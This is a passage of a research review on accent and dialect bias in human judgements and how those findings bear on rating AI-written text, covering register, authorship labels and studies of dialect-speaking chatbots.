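This result is weaker evidence against the effort explanation than it looks. The gap Lev-Ari and Keysar found would be about 0.25 points on a six-point scale. With 60 listeners split into two groups, the Italian study had a margin of error of roughly the same size, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the original. Its listeners also found the foreign speakers almost as easy to understand as the native ones (5.07 against 5.30 out of 6), so there was little difference in effort that could have affected their beliefs.

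The strongest support for the effort explanation comes from Grabka and Lev-Ari's *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*. In their study, 220 British listeners judged 50 statements, half in a native accent and half in a Polish one, and believed the native speakers more. The gap was smaller among listeners who had first heard stories in a Polish accent. Those listeners also transcribed Polish-accented sentences more accurately, and this improvement statistically accounted for 90% of the reduction in the gap. The effort explanation predicts this pattern, but familiarity may also make speakers seem less foreign, and this kind of statistical analysis can't fully separate the two effects.

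Lev-Ari was involved in both of the clear positive results with native listeners, while other teams have mostly found no effect. Differences in method may explain some of this. A second influence may also be working in the opposite direction and hiding the effect of effort.

Lorenzoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people *read* trivia statements that supposedly came from a native or a foreign speaker. The text was equally easy to read in both cases, and readers believed the foreign speaker more. The researchers suggest that people expect a foreigner to know things they don't know themselves.

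Truong and Weber discuss a similar idea, *pragmatic lenience*, or making allowances for someone who is less competent in the language. They tested it with child speakers aged 6 to 11. In one experiment, 27 German listeners believed the children slightly more than native adults (6.7 against 6.3 on a 14-point scale). In another, 49 listeners believed children and foreign-accented adults equally. Truong and Weber infer that listeners were lenient with both. The evidence is thin because people may simply like children, and the researchers never compared foreign and native adults directly.

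If effort lowers belief and lenience raises it, an experiment could find a penalty, a bonus or no effect. This would reconcile the results, but it would also make the effort explanation very hard to refute unless researchers measure both separately.

### Effort and opinions of the speaker

The effort of understanding an accent affects what listeners think of the speaker more reliably than whether they believe a statement. Shum, Tse and Wright (2026), in *Comprehension under threat*, review experiments with non-native speakers in which subtitles or transcripts improved ratings of status and solidarity, and background noise lowered them. The speaker's group stayed the same, so a stereotype alone can't explain the changes. They also note that listeners tend to rate speakers lower as their accents get stronger, which is hard to explain if an accent only tells listeners that the speaker is foreign.

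Poor recordings can also lower ratings when accent isn't the issue. In two experiments in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, viewers rated candidates as more hireable when the picture and sound were good (6.91 against 6.33, d = 0.44). This gap is almost as large as the average accent gap in hiring experiments. Warning viewers about the effect did not remove it. However, viewers may have blamed candidates for using bad equipment, so the effort of following a poor recording may not be the only cause.

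The Calgary hiring experiment gives a rough idea of how far listening effort could explain the lower ratings. Teló and colleagues found that a candidate whom listeners rated 10 points harder to understand scored about 4 points lower for employability. Once they controlled for ease of understanding, accent strength made no reliable difference. At that rate, the Spanish speakers' 21.7-point deficit in ease would lower their scores by 8.7 points, more than the whole hiring gap of 7.3 points.

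These figures don't prove that difficulty caused the low ratings, because the same listeners gave both scores, and a listener who dislikes a candidate may also rate him as hard to follow.

Difficulty also mattered more to some listeners than to others. Teló and colleagues asked listeners how far they agreed that accents reveal what a person is like and that speakers could get rid of their accents if they chose. Those who agreed more penalised hard-to-follow speakers more heavily. The effect was modest, explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings. It suggests that listeners judge a speaker more harshly when they hold him responsible for being hard to follow, rather than responding to the difficulty automatically.

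### What effort cannot explain

People in the British surveys ranked accents by name alone, without hearing any speech. Their rankings must come from beliefs about the accents or the people who have them, so the effort of understanding speech can't be the whole explanation.

Accents that are equally easy to understand don't always get equal ratings either. The listeners in Spain and Singapore who preferred Dutch-accented English understood the British and American accents just as well, though the difference in ratings favored the foreign accent.

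In the Australian study that ANU describes, accent affected ratings only for women's voices, which is even harder to explain by effort. Effort could produce this pattern only if accented women were harder to understand than accented men. A stereotype about a particular group of women seems more likely, although the study doesn't identify which belief is responsible.

In the meta-analysis by Spence and colleagues, the hiring gap varied with the status people attached to the accents, but not with how easy candidates were to understand. Spence told the University of Queensland that the bias may be stronger against accents that signal a minority racial or ethnic group, and said the comparison between Chinese-accented and American-accented English, for example, showed strong prejudice. That example alone can't separate prejudice from difficulty understanding, because many of the listeners may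 also have found the Chinese accent harder to follow.

Lorenzoni and colleagues compared opinions of a speaker with belief in the message more directly. They asked 109 other Italians to rate the 40 voices from their truth experiment. The raters scored the foreign speakers lower on 8 of 11 traits, including competence (4.69 against 5.20), success and honesty. Ratings of friendliness, sociability and education did not differ significantly. None of the trait ratings helped predict which statements the original listeners had believed. Only about ten people rated each trait, but the result suggests that listeners can think less of a speaker without doubting what the speaker says, at least when the subject is trivia and they know nothing depends on the answer.

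A stereotype can be as general as the belief that people with foreign accents are less American. Nguyen and Wellman asked 375 White Americans how typically American job candidates seemed. Candidates with a foreign accent seemed less typical, and for the White and Black candidates, these lower ratings were associated with weaker hiring recommendations. The pattern did not hold for the Asian candidate. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that people already see Asian Americans as more foreign, so an accent makes less difference. They did not manipulate how American a candidate seemed, so they can't show that seeming less American caused the weaker recommendations.

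### One voice with different faces

Research on how expectations affect listeners began with American undergraduates and their foreign teaching assistants. Rubin and Smith (1990), in *Effects of accent, ethnicity, and lecture topic on undergraduates' perceptions*, found that 40% of 92 students had avoided classes with non-native instructors. When the students heard lectures by speakers with Chinese accents, the instructor's apparent ethnicity and the lecture topic tended to affect their comprehension and their opinion of the instructor more than the accent's actual strength, which had few direct effects.

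In *Nonlanguage factors affecting undergraduates' judgments of nonnative English-speaking teaching assistants*, Rubin (1992) then removed the foreign accent. Students heard the same recording in standard American English and saw a photograph of either a White or an Asian instructor. According to Shum and colleagues, students who saw the Asian face thought the speech was more accented and harder to understand. Since the recording was the same, the difference must have come from what the students believed about the speaker.

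Kang and Rubin developed this into a way of measuring individual listeners in *Reverse Linguistic Stereotyping* (2009). In ordinary linguistic stereotyping, listeners identify a speaker's group from the accent and then judge the person. In *reverse* linguistic stereotyping, they start with a belief about the speaker's group and misjudge the speech because of it. Kang and Rubin paired one recording with different faces and used the change in ratings to measure how prone each listener was to do this. They also recorded each listener's contact with other cultures, such as the proportion of their friends who were non-native speakers.

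Hearing and judging are hard to separate in such experiments. A student who sees an Asian face might hear different sounds, or might hear the voice correctly but still rate it as more accented because that seems the sensible answer for a foreign instructor. The Psychonomic Society's *You heard that right* describes later research that supports the second possibility, finding that expectations influenced how people judged an accent but not how they perceived it.

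Tests of comprehension give mixed results. Shum and colleagues describe a study in which instructors with more negative attitudes to international students' language skills rated non-native speech as harder to understand, but transcribed it about as accurately as other instructors. This suggests that their attitudes affected only their judgement. But Rubin (2011), in *The Power of Prejudice in Accent Perception*, reports that students understand less of a standard American voice when they believe the speaker is foreign. They may have stopped paying attention, which would reduce how much they learned without changing how the words sounded.

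The effect of faces doesn't always appear. Nguyen and Wellman played one standard American recording with photographs of a White, a Black and an Asian man. In their pilot, listeners rated the Asian candidate about a point more fluent than the White one on a seven-point scale, the reverse of what Rubin found. The difference seemed to come from the standard-accent recordings. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had split the 110 listeners among six conditions, so it may be chance. In the main experiment, foreign accents lowered hiring recommendations, but the candidate's race had no significant effect on them. Job candidates may also evoke different stereotypes from teaching assistants, and American attitudes may have changed in the three decades between the studies. In 2011, Rubin advised researchers to keep their methods simple and to replicate.

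Expectations can also come from political conflict. Between 2018 and 2020, a period that included mass protests in Hong Kong against an extradition bill, Shum and colleagues asked 691 students there whose first language was Cantonese how threatened they felt by people from mainland China. About half the students heard Cantonese from native speakers and from mainlanders with a Putonghua (Mandarin) accent. The more threatened these students felt, the stronger they thought the mainlanders' accents were and the harder they found them to understand. They also rated those speakers as less competent. The other students heard Putonghua, and those who felt more threatened did not find Hongkongers' accents in that language stronger or harder to understand.

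Shum and colleagues did not manipulate the sense of threat, so something else about the students may explain the link. Attitudes also do not always affect how hard speech seems to understand. In Calgary, listeners who thought accents reveal a person's character did not find speakers significantly harder to understand, but they penalised difficulty more.

### Which explanation fits which rating?

Of the three explanations for why listeners believe accented statements less, effort has the best support, but the support is weak. Stereotypes did not predict belief in the Swiss or Italian experiments, and readers who thought a written statement came from a foreigner believed it more. Some results do support effort, including those from the experiment with Polish accents. Even if the effect is real, it was about 5% of the scale in Lev-Ari and Keysar's original figures, and it seems to depend on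 conditions researchers haven't yet identified.

Stereotypes best explain why listeners rate speakers with foreign accents as less competent. People rank accents from their names alone, and they rate these speakers lower on competence even when accent makes no difference to whether they believe the speakers' statements. Experiments with noise and subtitles show that the effort of listening also contributes, probably because listeners dislike speech that is hard to understand and blame the speaker.

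The evidence on employability appears to conflict. Ease of understanding was the strongest predictor in the Calgary study by Teló and colleagues, but it made no difference in the meta-analysis by Spence and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that the meta-analysis compared whole studies, while the Calgary study compared individual ratings within one experiment. Comparing individual ratings makes an effect easier to detect, but it also lets a listener's general opinion of a candidate influence the scores for both ease of understanding and employability.

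The Hong Kong results suggest that hostility to a group may make its speech seem harder to understand, in which case some of what researchers attribute to effort is prejudice. Researchers can separate the two by changing the sound, but not by asking listeners how hard someone was to follow. The experiments with poor video and audio suggest that difficulty alone may lower hiring ratings, but it can't explain accent penalties that fall only on women. Lower employability ratings therefore most likely come from a mixture of effort and stereotype, in proportions that vary with the accent and the listener.

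There is good evidence that listeners' expectations affect how accented or difficult they *say* speech is, but much less evidence that expectations change what they hear. Expectations probably affect hiring mainly by adding to the other two causes, when a listener who expects a foreigner to be hard to follow reports more difficulty and then holds it against the candidate.

The penalty for an accent can be large enough to outweigh what a candidate says. Roessel and Schoel (2019) varied both accent and the quality of candidates' arguments. Listeners rated candidates with a strong accent lower than those who sounded native, to the point where better arguments made no difference. The listeners' feelings and their impressions of competence accounted for much of the penalty. Unpleasant feelings could come from the effort of understanding the accent or from prejudice, so this result doesn't settle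 which matters more.

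## Which of these causes could apply to text written by a machine?

The accent findings apply to AI outputs only if three claims hold. Writing must contain something that affects readers as an accent affects listeners. That feature must be irrelevant to the answer's quality, because otherwise marking it down would be fair. Readers must also react to a machine's language roughly as they do to a person's.

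Accent experiments can't show whether readers penalize writing in a non-standard register. The mock interviews that Levon and colleagues recorded differed only in pronunciation, so transcripts of the same answer would be identical in every accent. Any penalty for an AI's text must come from its grammar, vocabulary, spelling or tone, so the evidence has to come from studies of people reading.

### How readers treat non-standard writing

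The clearest test took place inside a real exam, a one-hour essay test that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue their studies. For *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) took three essays from earlier years: one that had failed, one that had passed and one that had earned a high pass. They corrected all the surface mistakes, then made three versions of each essay with eight new mistakes in each version. One version had features of African American English (AAE), such as "hisself" for "himself". Another had mistakes typical of people who learned English as a second language, such as missing articles. The third had the spelling and punctuation mistakes that writers of standard English make. The exam's administrator mixed the nine essays into the normal marking, so the graders who gave the 358 ratings didn't know they were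 taking part in a study.

Graders were most likely to fail the AAE version at every level. The table compares its odds of failing (the chance of failing divided by the chance of passing) with those of the same essay containing other mistakes.

| Original result of the essay | AAE odds as a multiple of second-language odds | AAE odds as a multiple of standard-English odds |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 4.2 | 2.1 |
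| Pass | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| High pass | 4.2 | 9.1 |

These differences are large. If graders failed the middle essay 20% of the time when it had standard-English mistakes, a ratio of 6.1 means they failed it about 60% of the time when it had AAE features. The figure of 2.1 follows from two other ratios in the study and is the only one of the six that the researchers don't report as significant. AAE features seem to have hurt better essays more, though about 40 ratings per version are too few to be sure of that trend.

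Reading effort doesn't explain the result well. None of the mistakes obscured the meaning, and missing articles should slow a reader at least as much as "hisself" does. Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that graders make allowances for people who are still learning English but think a native speaker should know better. They also suggest that graders have absorbed a long-standing contempt for AAE.

The researchers accept that "hisself" may simply be a worse mistake than a misplaced comma, whoever writes it, although the belief that it is worse may itself come from the dialect's low status. Their claim that graders were lenient with second-language writers is less secure. Dividing one column of the table by the other shows that, for the weakest essay, the odds of failing were about half as high with second-language mistakes as with standard-English mistakes, but for the strongest essay they were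 about twice as high. Every version contained mistakes, so the study can't show how much AAE raises the odds of failing compared with flawless standard English.

Smaller mistakes affect what readers think of the writer. In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Boland and Queen (2016) had 83 Americans read 12 short emails from people who wanted to share a house. Some emails were correct, some had two to four typing errors such as "abuot", and some had two to four confusions such as "your" for "you're". Both kinds of mistake lowered ratings of the writer, and the effect did not depend on the reader's age or education. A University of Michigan article describes a similar experiment by Jane Vignovic and Lori Foster Thompson, in which students thought a possible colleague was less intelligent, conscientious and trustworthy when an email contained many grammatical errors.

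The kind of mistake matters because "abuot" looks like haste, while "your" for "you're" may look like ignorance. In earlier work, Boland and Queen found that typing errors were easier to notice but mainly affected judgements of academic ability, whereas word confusions also affected social judgements. If effort were the only cause, the more noticeable errors should have done at least as much damage. *How Typos Affect Perception of Intelligence*, a student project at Berkeley by Benge, Jiang and Fogarty (2021), found a similar pattern among 265 participants. Typing errors in social media posts lowered the writer's perceived intelligence by 0.56 points out of 7, and misspellings based on the sound of a word, which novelists also use to represent accents, lowered it by 1.14.

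Such inferences about people may be partly correct. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues (2019), in *Grammar Matters*, gave readers one cover letter with no grammatical errors, two per 100 words, or four. Readers thought the applicant less capable and less hard-working when the letter had errors, and the researchers propose that people who write more correctly really are, on average, more conscientious and intelligent. Even if that is right, it doesn't carry over to machines. A model that writes "your" for "you're" doesn't do so because it made too little effort at school, and researchers would have to test separately whether its clumsier answers are more often wrong.

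Evidence from experts is weaker. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four research summaries. The non-standard versions, which contained phrases such as "development of the tone in bilingual child", received lower ratings, but the difference was barely significant (p = .048) and only 37 people finished the survey. Because of a set-up error, only two of the summaries appeared in both versions. One was rated higher in standard English, and the other showed no such difference.

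Lepp and Smith's *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025) used far more data but had no experimental control. It covered 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2018 and 2024. Reviewers didn't see authors' names, yet papers with more authors in countries where English is less widely spoken received lower scores and more complaints about the writing. This held after the researchers accounted for the reviewers' other comments, though the papers may still have differed in quality.

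After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, authors could easily correct their grammar. If grammar alone had caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk considerably. For most groups it shrank only slightly, and the change could be due to chance. Authors in China were the exception, as reviewers no longer scored them below average. Interviews with 14 volunteers suggest one reason the change was so small, though they can't show how common it is. Some reviewers had begun to treat ChatGPT's style, with its flowery phrases and words like "delve", as a sign that the author wasn't a native speaker. One of them, who had also distrusted papers with grammatical mistakes, saw the contradiction: "Damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" The effort of reading faulty English can't easily explain this reaction, because the polished text had no mistakes.

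An experiment on subtitles in *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) gives better support for effort as a cause. The researchers took one-minute clips of four men giving TED talks in India and used AI software to give each man an Indian or an American accent. Each of the 207 viewers saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles based on Google Meet's automatic transcription, which made about three errors for every ten words in the researchers' tests. The faulty subtitles lowered ratings of the speaker by almost half a point on a five-point scale and ratings of the content by about 0.4 points. Viewers also thought the speaker was less knowledgeable, although they could hear him say the right words.

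Accent made no significant difference to the ratings, with or without subtitle errors. That is weak evidence against accent bias, because a pre-test had found only a small difference between the two voices. The effect of the subtitle errors is more relevant to AI, since viewers gave speakers lower ratings for mistakes made by software. Kadoma and colleagues didn't ask viewers whom they blamed. A stereotype about Indian speakers can't be the reason, because ratings fell about as much for the American-accented voices. The errors probably made the talks harder to follow, and viewers let that affect their opinion of everything else. Readers could judge a hard-to-read AI answer in the same way, though three errors in ten words is far more than such answers normally contain.

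### When register is part of quality

A lower score for non-standard language is a bias only if the language is irrelevant to what the rater has to judge. Accent researchers can usually assume that it is, because how a candidate pronounces "order" has nothing to do with legal knowledge, and few people can change their accent at will. But an AI model can write in almost any register on request, so when it uses an unexpected one, a rater may fairly conclude that it misunderstood the task.

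Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. The model gets the sum, the deadline and the law right, but writes in slang: "Mate, you've been sat on my cash since June." A rater should mark this down because the landlord is less likely to take the letter seriously, and a court might read it later.

It is less likely to succeed, though, partly because landlords and judges are prejudiced against slang. A rater without these prejudices may still be right to expect them in others. Johnson and VanBrackle raise a similar possibility about the exam in Georgia, where graders may have failed AAE essays to prepare students for employers who would judge their writing as harshly. This argument applies only to text that someone else will judge. If the tenant had asked in slang what the law says, an answer in slang would be fine, and a stiff legal one might be worse. The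 slang also gives the rater no reason to lower a separate score for legal accuracy.

Suppose someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and the model writes: "Suppose only finite many prime. Multiply all, add one. This number have prime divisor, but no prime in list divide it. So list not complete." The English is clumsy, but the proof is correct. It deserves full marks if the question is whether the proof works, but a lower score is fair if the user wanted a textbook page, because the text would need rewriting.

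Clumsy language can also make the mathematics unclear. "There is prime bigger than any number" is true if it means that every number has a larger prime, and false if it means that one prime is larger than every number. A rater could fairly object to this ambiguity, but the missing article doesn't cause it, because "There is a prime bigger than any number" is just as ambiguous.

The two cases suggest a test for whether register is part of an answer's quality. It is if rewriting the answer in another register, without changing its content, would let the user do something with it that they couldn't do before, such as send it, follow it or rely on its exact meaning. An improvement in the rater's impression alone is not enough.

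Some institutions already judge content separately from language. *Journal editors and reviewers need to evaluate papers on scientific merit*, an Elsevier article, quotes a journal whose policy is to accept papers for their "scientific rather than grammatical content". The article notes that "many researches", which is not standard English, appears in more than 56,000 of Elsevier's papers. *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, a study of trainee teachers, argues that teachers should judge spelling and content independently because they reflect different skills, and a teacher who mixes them up won't know which one a pupil needs to practise. An overall score from 1 to 7 for an AI answer mixes language and content in the same way. *Content vs. Form* (2026) tries to separate them afterwards by having language models rewrite school essays in several styles while keeping the arguments the same.

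A model's ability to choose its register also affects blame. In the Calgary hiring experiment, listeners who thought that speakers could drop their accents, and that accents reveal character, penalised hard-to-follow speech more heavily. The belief about choice is largely true of AI models, though largely false of people. Readers also know that a model can write standard English, so they may judge its mistakes as they would a native speaker's, without any allowance they make for a human learner.

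### Can a machine be a stigmatised speaker?

Stereotypes about accents are beliefs about groups of people, and a machine doesn't belong to any of them. Readers could still stereotype a machine in two ways. Its language might remind them of the people who normally use it, so that they rate an answer in AAE lower out of prejudice against Black Americans, even though no Black American wrote it. The pilot listener in Oman rated his own aunt as less educated in Baluchi than in Arabic, which suggests that knowing the true source doesn't always prevent this. Readers might also look down on machines in general.

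Beliefs about an author can affect grades even when the writing stays the same. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers graded the same piece of second-grade writing more harshly when clues suggested that a Black child had written it. *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, in Education Next, reports that the difference nearly disappeared when teachers used a rubric with specific criteria. *Influence of Social-Class Information and Spelling Mistakes on Judgment of Essays* varied both the spelling and the supposed author's social class. Its 244 student teachers gave lower marks to an essay with many spelling mistakes and to one they believed a lower-class pupil had written. An experiment that varies only the language or only the supposed author cannot measure the effect of the other.

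In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) changed only whether a text was labelled as written by a human or a machine. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They picked 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation, including Cockney, sonnet and science fiction, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write its own version of each.

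The 556 human participants each compared five pairs and chose the version that better matched the style. Thirteen language models did the same task. Some participants saw no authors' names, some saw the true ones, and some saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's version was labeled as Queneau's.

| Who chose | GPT-4's version chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
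|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions and the models had no preference. With labels, both groups favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written. This shift was two and a half times as large in the models as in people, and all 13 models showed it.

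The shift measures the effect of the supposed source, not register, because each pair contained the same two texts under every set of labels. Any dislike of Cockney spelling would apply equally in every column, so subtracting one column from another removes it and leaves only the effect of the names. A test of register would have to keep the name fixed and change only the language. The column without labels doesn't do this, because GPT-4's versions differed from Queneau's in wit, length and much else besides style.

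The original labels contrasted a famous author with a piece of software, so some of the shift might reflect Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the language models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The shifts were about as large. They didn't repeat it with people, so the 13.7-point shift among people may partly reflect Queneau's reputation. In a second study, 14 models judged versions written by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points, so the effect isn't specific to GPT-4's writing. The main experiment dates from spring 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

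The Cockney pair shows how far a label can change a judgement of dialect. Wright's translation spells out the accent ("ain't ve most funniest look'n' geezer"), while GPT-4 mostly wrote standard spelling with words like "bloke". The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 trials when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. People's choices moved by only 11.6 points. The models' explanations also changed, from praise for Wright's "extensive phonetic representation" when her version was labelled as human to "nearly incomprehensible" and "caricatured" when it was labelled as a machine's. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may be justifications rather than causes, but they resemble the reports of students who heard a stronger accent when they saw an Asian face.

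People did not favor text labeled as human work when they had a rule to check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. The language models chose this failed version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% when it was labeled as human work. People chose it 39% of the time under the correct label and 18% under the false one, although only about 30 people judged the pair under each set of labels. A source effect may therefore be smaller for answers people can verify than for literary style.

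Most raters who compare AI outputs know that a machine wrote both. A low opinion of machines then affects both answers equally and cancels out, though it could still lower the scores raters give to one answer at a time. It would also matter in comparisons if the register of one answer made it seem more like a machine's work than the other. The conference reviewers whom Lepp and Smith interviewed judged from style alone whether a machine had written a text, reading ornate phrases as ChatGPT's and concise jargon as an expert's.

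### Predictions for four kinds of text

Effort, stereotype and expectation lead to different predictions about how readers will rate an AI's text. The table assumes that the content is equally good in every case and that the request doesn't call for a particular register. The predictions for effort and stereotype compare each kind of text with plain standard English. Expectation depends on who readers think the author is, so its column compares reactions to the same text under two beliefs about who wrote it.

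| Kind of text | Effort | Stereotype | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, such as AAE | Lower ratings from readers who don't know the dialect, and no penalty from those who do | Lower ratings for competence, even from readers who understand it easily | Authentic if a speaker of the dialect seems to have written it, exaggerated if a machine does |
| Second-language English | Ratings fall as mistakes become more frequent | Lower ratings for competence, though perhaps a smaller penalty than for dialect | Understandable mistakes from a learner, a malfunction from a machine |
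| Clipped technical notes | Lower ratings from newcomers, equal or higher ones from specialists | Higher ratings, because the style suggests an expert | Efficient from an engineer, incomplete from a machine |
| Ornate formal prose | Lower ratings, because long sentences take work | Higher ratings if it suggests education, lower if it suggests someone relying on a chatbot | Accomplished from a person, formulaic from a machine |

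The stereotype prediction for dialect has the best support, which comes from the exam in Georgia. The stereotype prediction for clipped notes is little more than a guess, since it rests on one reviewer's comment to Lepp and Smith. The predictions in the expectation column extend a finding about literary style to practical writing, where readers may care less about who the author is.

If all the readers use only standard English, their ratings of dialect are a poor test of whether a penalty comes from reading effort or from stereotype, because both explanations predict one. Readers who grew up with the dialect should have no trouble understanding it, so any penalty they gave would have to come from its low status. Ornate prose allows a test with any readers. If they say it is harder to follow than a plain version with the same content and still score it higher, its prestige must outweigh the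 effort of reading it.

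## Do people trust AI answers less when they are in dialect or slang?

Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested 498 speakers of African American English (AAE) and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary of LGBTQ+ and drag communities. The AAE speakers trusted an AI agent slightly less when it used AAE than when it used standard English, and about 70% of them preferred the standard version. The Queer slang speakers were evenly split between the slang and standard versions.

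Both groups judged their own variety, so reading effort is unlikely to explain much of the penalty. The low status of AAE could explain it, since speakers can still be biased against their own variety. But people might also dislike a clumsy imitation, or feel that a machine shouldn't talk that way.

### Suggestions without answers

Participants watched two short videos, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each, they got ten questions about details that few viewers notice, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For one video, an agent offered suggestions in standard English. For the other, a different agent used the participant's own variety. Participants saw only the opening of each suggestion, such as "Of course, I think it's..." or "Fa sho, I feel like it's...", not the answer. They could accept the suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They were told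 they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and receive a penalty for accepting wrong ones.

Participants couldn't judge whether the answer was plausible because it was hidden, so their choice depended on the wording. The results cover the 399 AAE speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who said one agent "definitely" used their variety and the other didn't use it at all.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
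|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, standard v own variety | 72% v 68% (d = 0.12) | 71% v 69% (d = 0.08, not significant) |
| Trust | Higher for standard (d = 0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (d = 0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower for standard (d = 0.22) | Lower for standard (d = 0.25) |
| Sense of human contact | No significant difference | Higher for slang (d = 0.23) |
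| Preferred the standard agent | 70% (d = 0.44) | 50% (d = 0.01) |

Basoah and colleagues write in their abstract that both groups relied more on the standard agent, but their test found no significant difference for Queer slang speakers. The two groups' gaps in reliance, 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points, are also too close for a study of this size to show that the groups behaved differently. The groups clearly differed only in their opinions of the agents.

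The d of 0.44 for preference is the distance from an even split (0.70 − 0.50) divided by the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice, about 0.46. It measures something different from the accent gap in hiring experiments, though the two values look similar.

Although 70% of the AAE speakers preferred the standard agent, on average they accepted only about one more suggestion in 28 from it than from the other. A reward model trained on preferences like these would score the standard version about 0.85 higher (ln(0.70/0.30)), even though they relied on the two agents almost equally.

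GPT-4 translated the standard suggestions into AAE, and sometimes it also made them sound less sure. For example, "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", and "I believe it's" became "think it's". Basoah and colleagues had taken the standard phrases from an earlier experiment that measured how often people relied on each. People relied on "I believe it's" 64% of the time and "I think it's" 44%, and on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time and "I would say it's" 52%. The AAE versions replaced "believe" with "think" and "answer" with "say". If the earlier percentages held here, these two changes alone would lower average reliance over ten questions by 3.6 points, which is the whole gap.

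The Queer slang versions kept the expressions of confidence word for word, as in "Hi henny, I'm fairly certain it's". This makes them a cleaner test of whether the language variety itself affects reliance, and they produced the smaller gap.

The AAE may not have been good AAE, either. Groups of five people picked from a list the dialect that each phrase most resembled, and the researchers kept phrases that at least four people matched to AAE. These people didn't have to speak AAE, and a caricature could easily pass such a test. One phrase that passed was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", which participants saw under the question about the watch. In AAE, an unchanged "be" marks something habitual or repeated, so a speaker would be unlikely to use it for the colour of one watch in one video.

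### Written AAE and a Black voice

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, varied the strength of the dialect. They took 100 ten-turn conversations between a user and a chatbot in a role such as doctor or teacher. Three language models each rewrote the chatbot's turns in light, medium and heavy AAE. Twelve students who had grown up around AAE and often used it rated these nine versions and a standard one, on five-point scales, for traits such as warmth, trustworthiness and fitness for the role.

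The standard version scored best on every trait, and its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and fitness for the role. Light and medium African American English (AAE) generally scored above the midpoint of the scale for warmth and trustworthiness, while heavy AAE often scored at or below it. The heavy versions averaged more than three respelled pronunciations per turn, and Finch and colleagues think these made the language seem exaggerated and offensive. People seldom spell out their own accent, so a chatbot that does may seem to be mocking it.

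Eight students also rated spoken versions. The researchers cloned an African American speaker's voice from a recorded interview. When this voice read the standard wording, it scored higher than a standard American voice on every conversational trait, including how well the chatbot seemed to understand the user. It still scored higher on warmth, similarity to the listener and preference when the wording was in light AAE, but it scored lower on most traits when the wording was in heavy AAE.

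These listeners didn't seem to mind a machine that sounded Black. But the study had only one cloned voice per accent, and the standard-accent voice came from audiobook readings. Listeners may simply have preferred someone chatting in an interview to someone reading aloud. The improvements were also modest, and eight students can't represent AAE speakers in general.

### When do AAE speakers want AAE from a machine?

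In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) found that the answer depends on the situation. They asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English a model should use in settings that included work assistants, customer service, email and text messages. Most wanted the model either to use standard English or to let them switch between standard and African American English. Standard English was especially popular for email. For text messages, more people accepted a model that detected and matched their variety.

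A quiz about a video is probably closer to a work task than to a text message. Basoah and colleagues also wrote all their questions in standard English, so the AAE replies may have seemed out of place. One Queer slang speaker said that "there's a time and a place to use it", and that this wasn't one.

A preference like this is not necessarily a mistake. Users may decide how they want a machine to talk to them, just as the tenant in the earlier example may want a formal letter. But Sandoval and colleagues point out that discrimination at school and work has given Black Americans good reason to keep AAE for private life. The sense that AAE doesn't suit formal tasks may therefore result from prejudice, even among people who speak AAE.

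### Regional and foreign accents in synthetic voices

The evidence on other accented voices is thin. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) had 33 teachers work in small groups with an AI partner that had a British, Indian or African American accent. Their tasks included ranking items to save from a sinking ship. The model that wrote the partner's replies had no information about the accent. Ratings of the AI partner's competence, manners and personality did not differ significantly between accents.

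The researchers concluded from recordings and from teachers' drawings of the agent that groups treated the British voice as a tool and the other two more as colleagues. But a different researcher ran the groups for each accent, so the researcher's manner could have caused the difference. A technical fault also prevented two of the four groups assigned to the African American voice from hearing any sound.

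In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate commercial synthetic voices that Speechify and ElevenLabs offered as having the listener's own accent. The ratings for quality did not differ significantly between American, British, Australian, Indian and African accents. However, only 12% of listeners recognised ElevenLabs' Indian voices as Indian and only 10% recognised its African voices as African. Most took these voices for American or British. Because these voices had largely lost their accent, the similar ratings are weak evidence about accent bias.

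Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people. One Indian participant said the only Indian accent a voice assistant offered sometimes felt like mockery, and used the default voice instead. A poor imitation can make speakers avoid their own variety even when they would welcome a good version.

### Three readings

The findings on text allow at least three interpretations. People may look down on the variety, they may dislike a bad imitation of it, or they may feel that a machine shouldn't use it.

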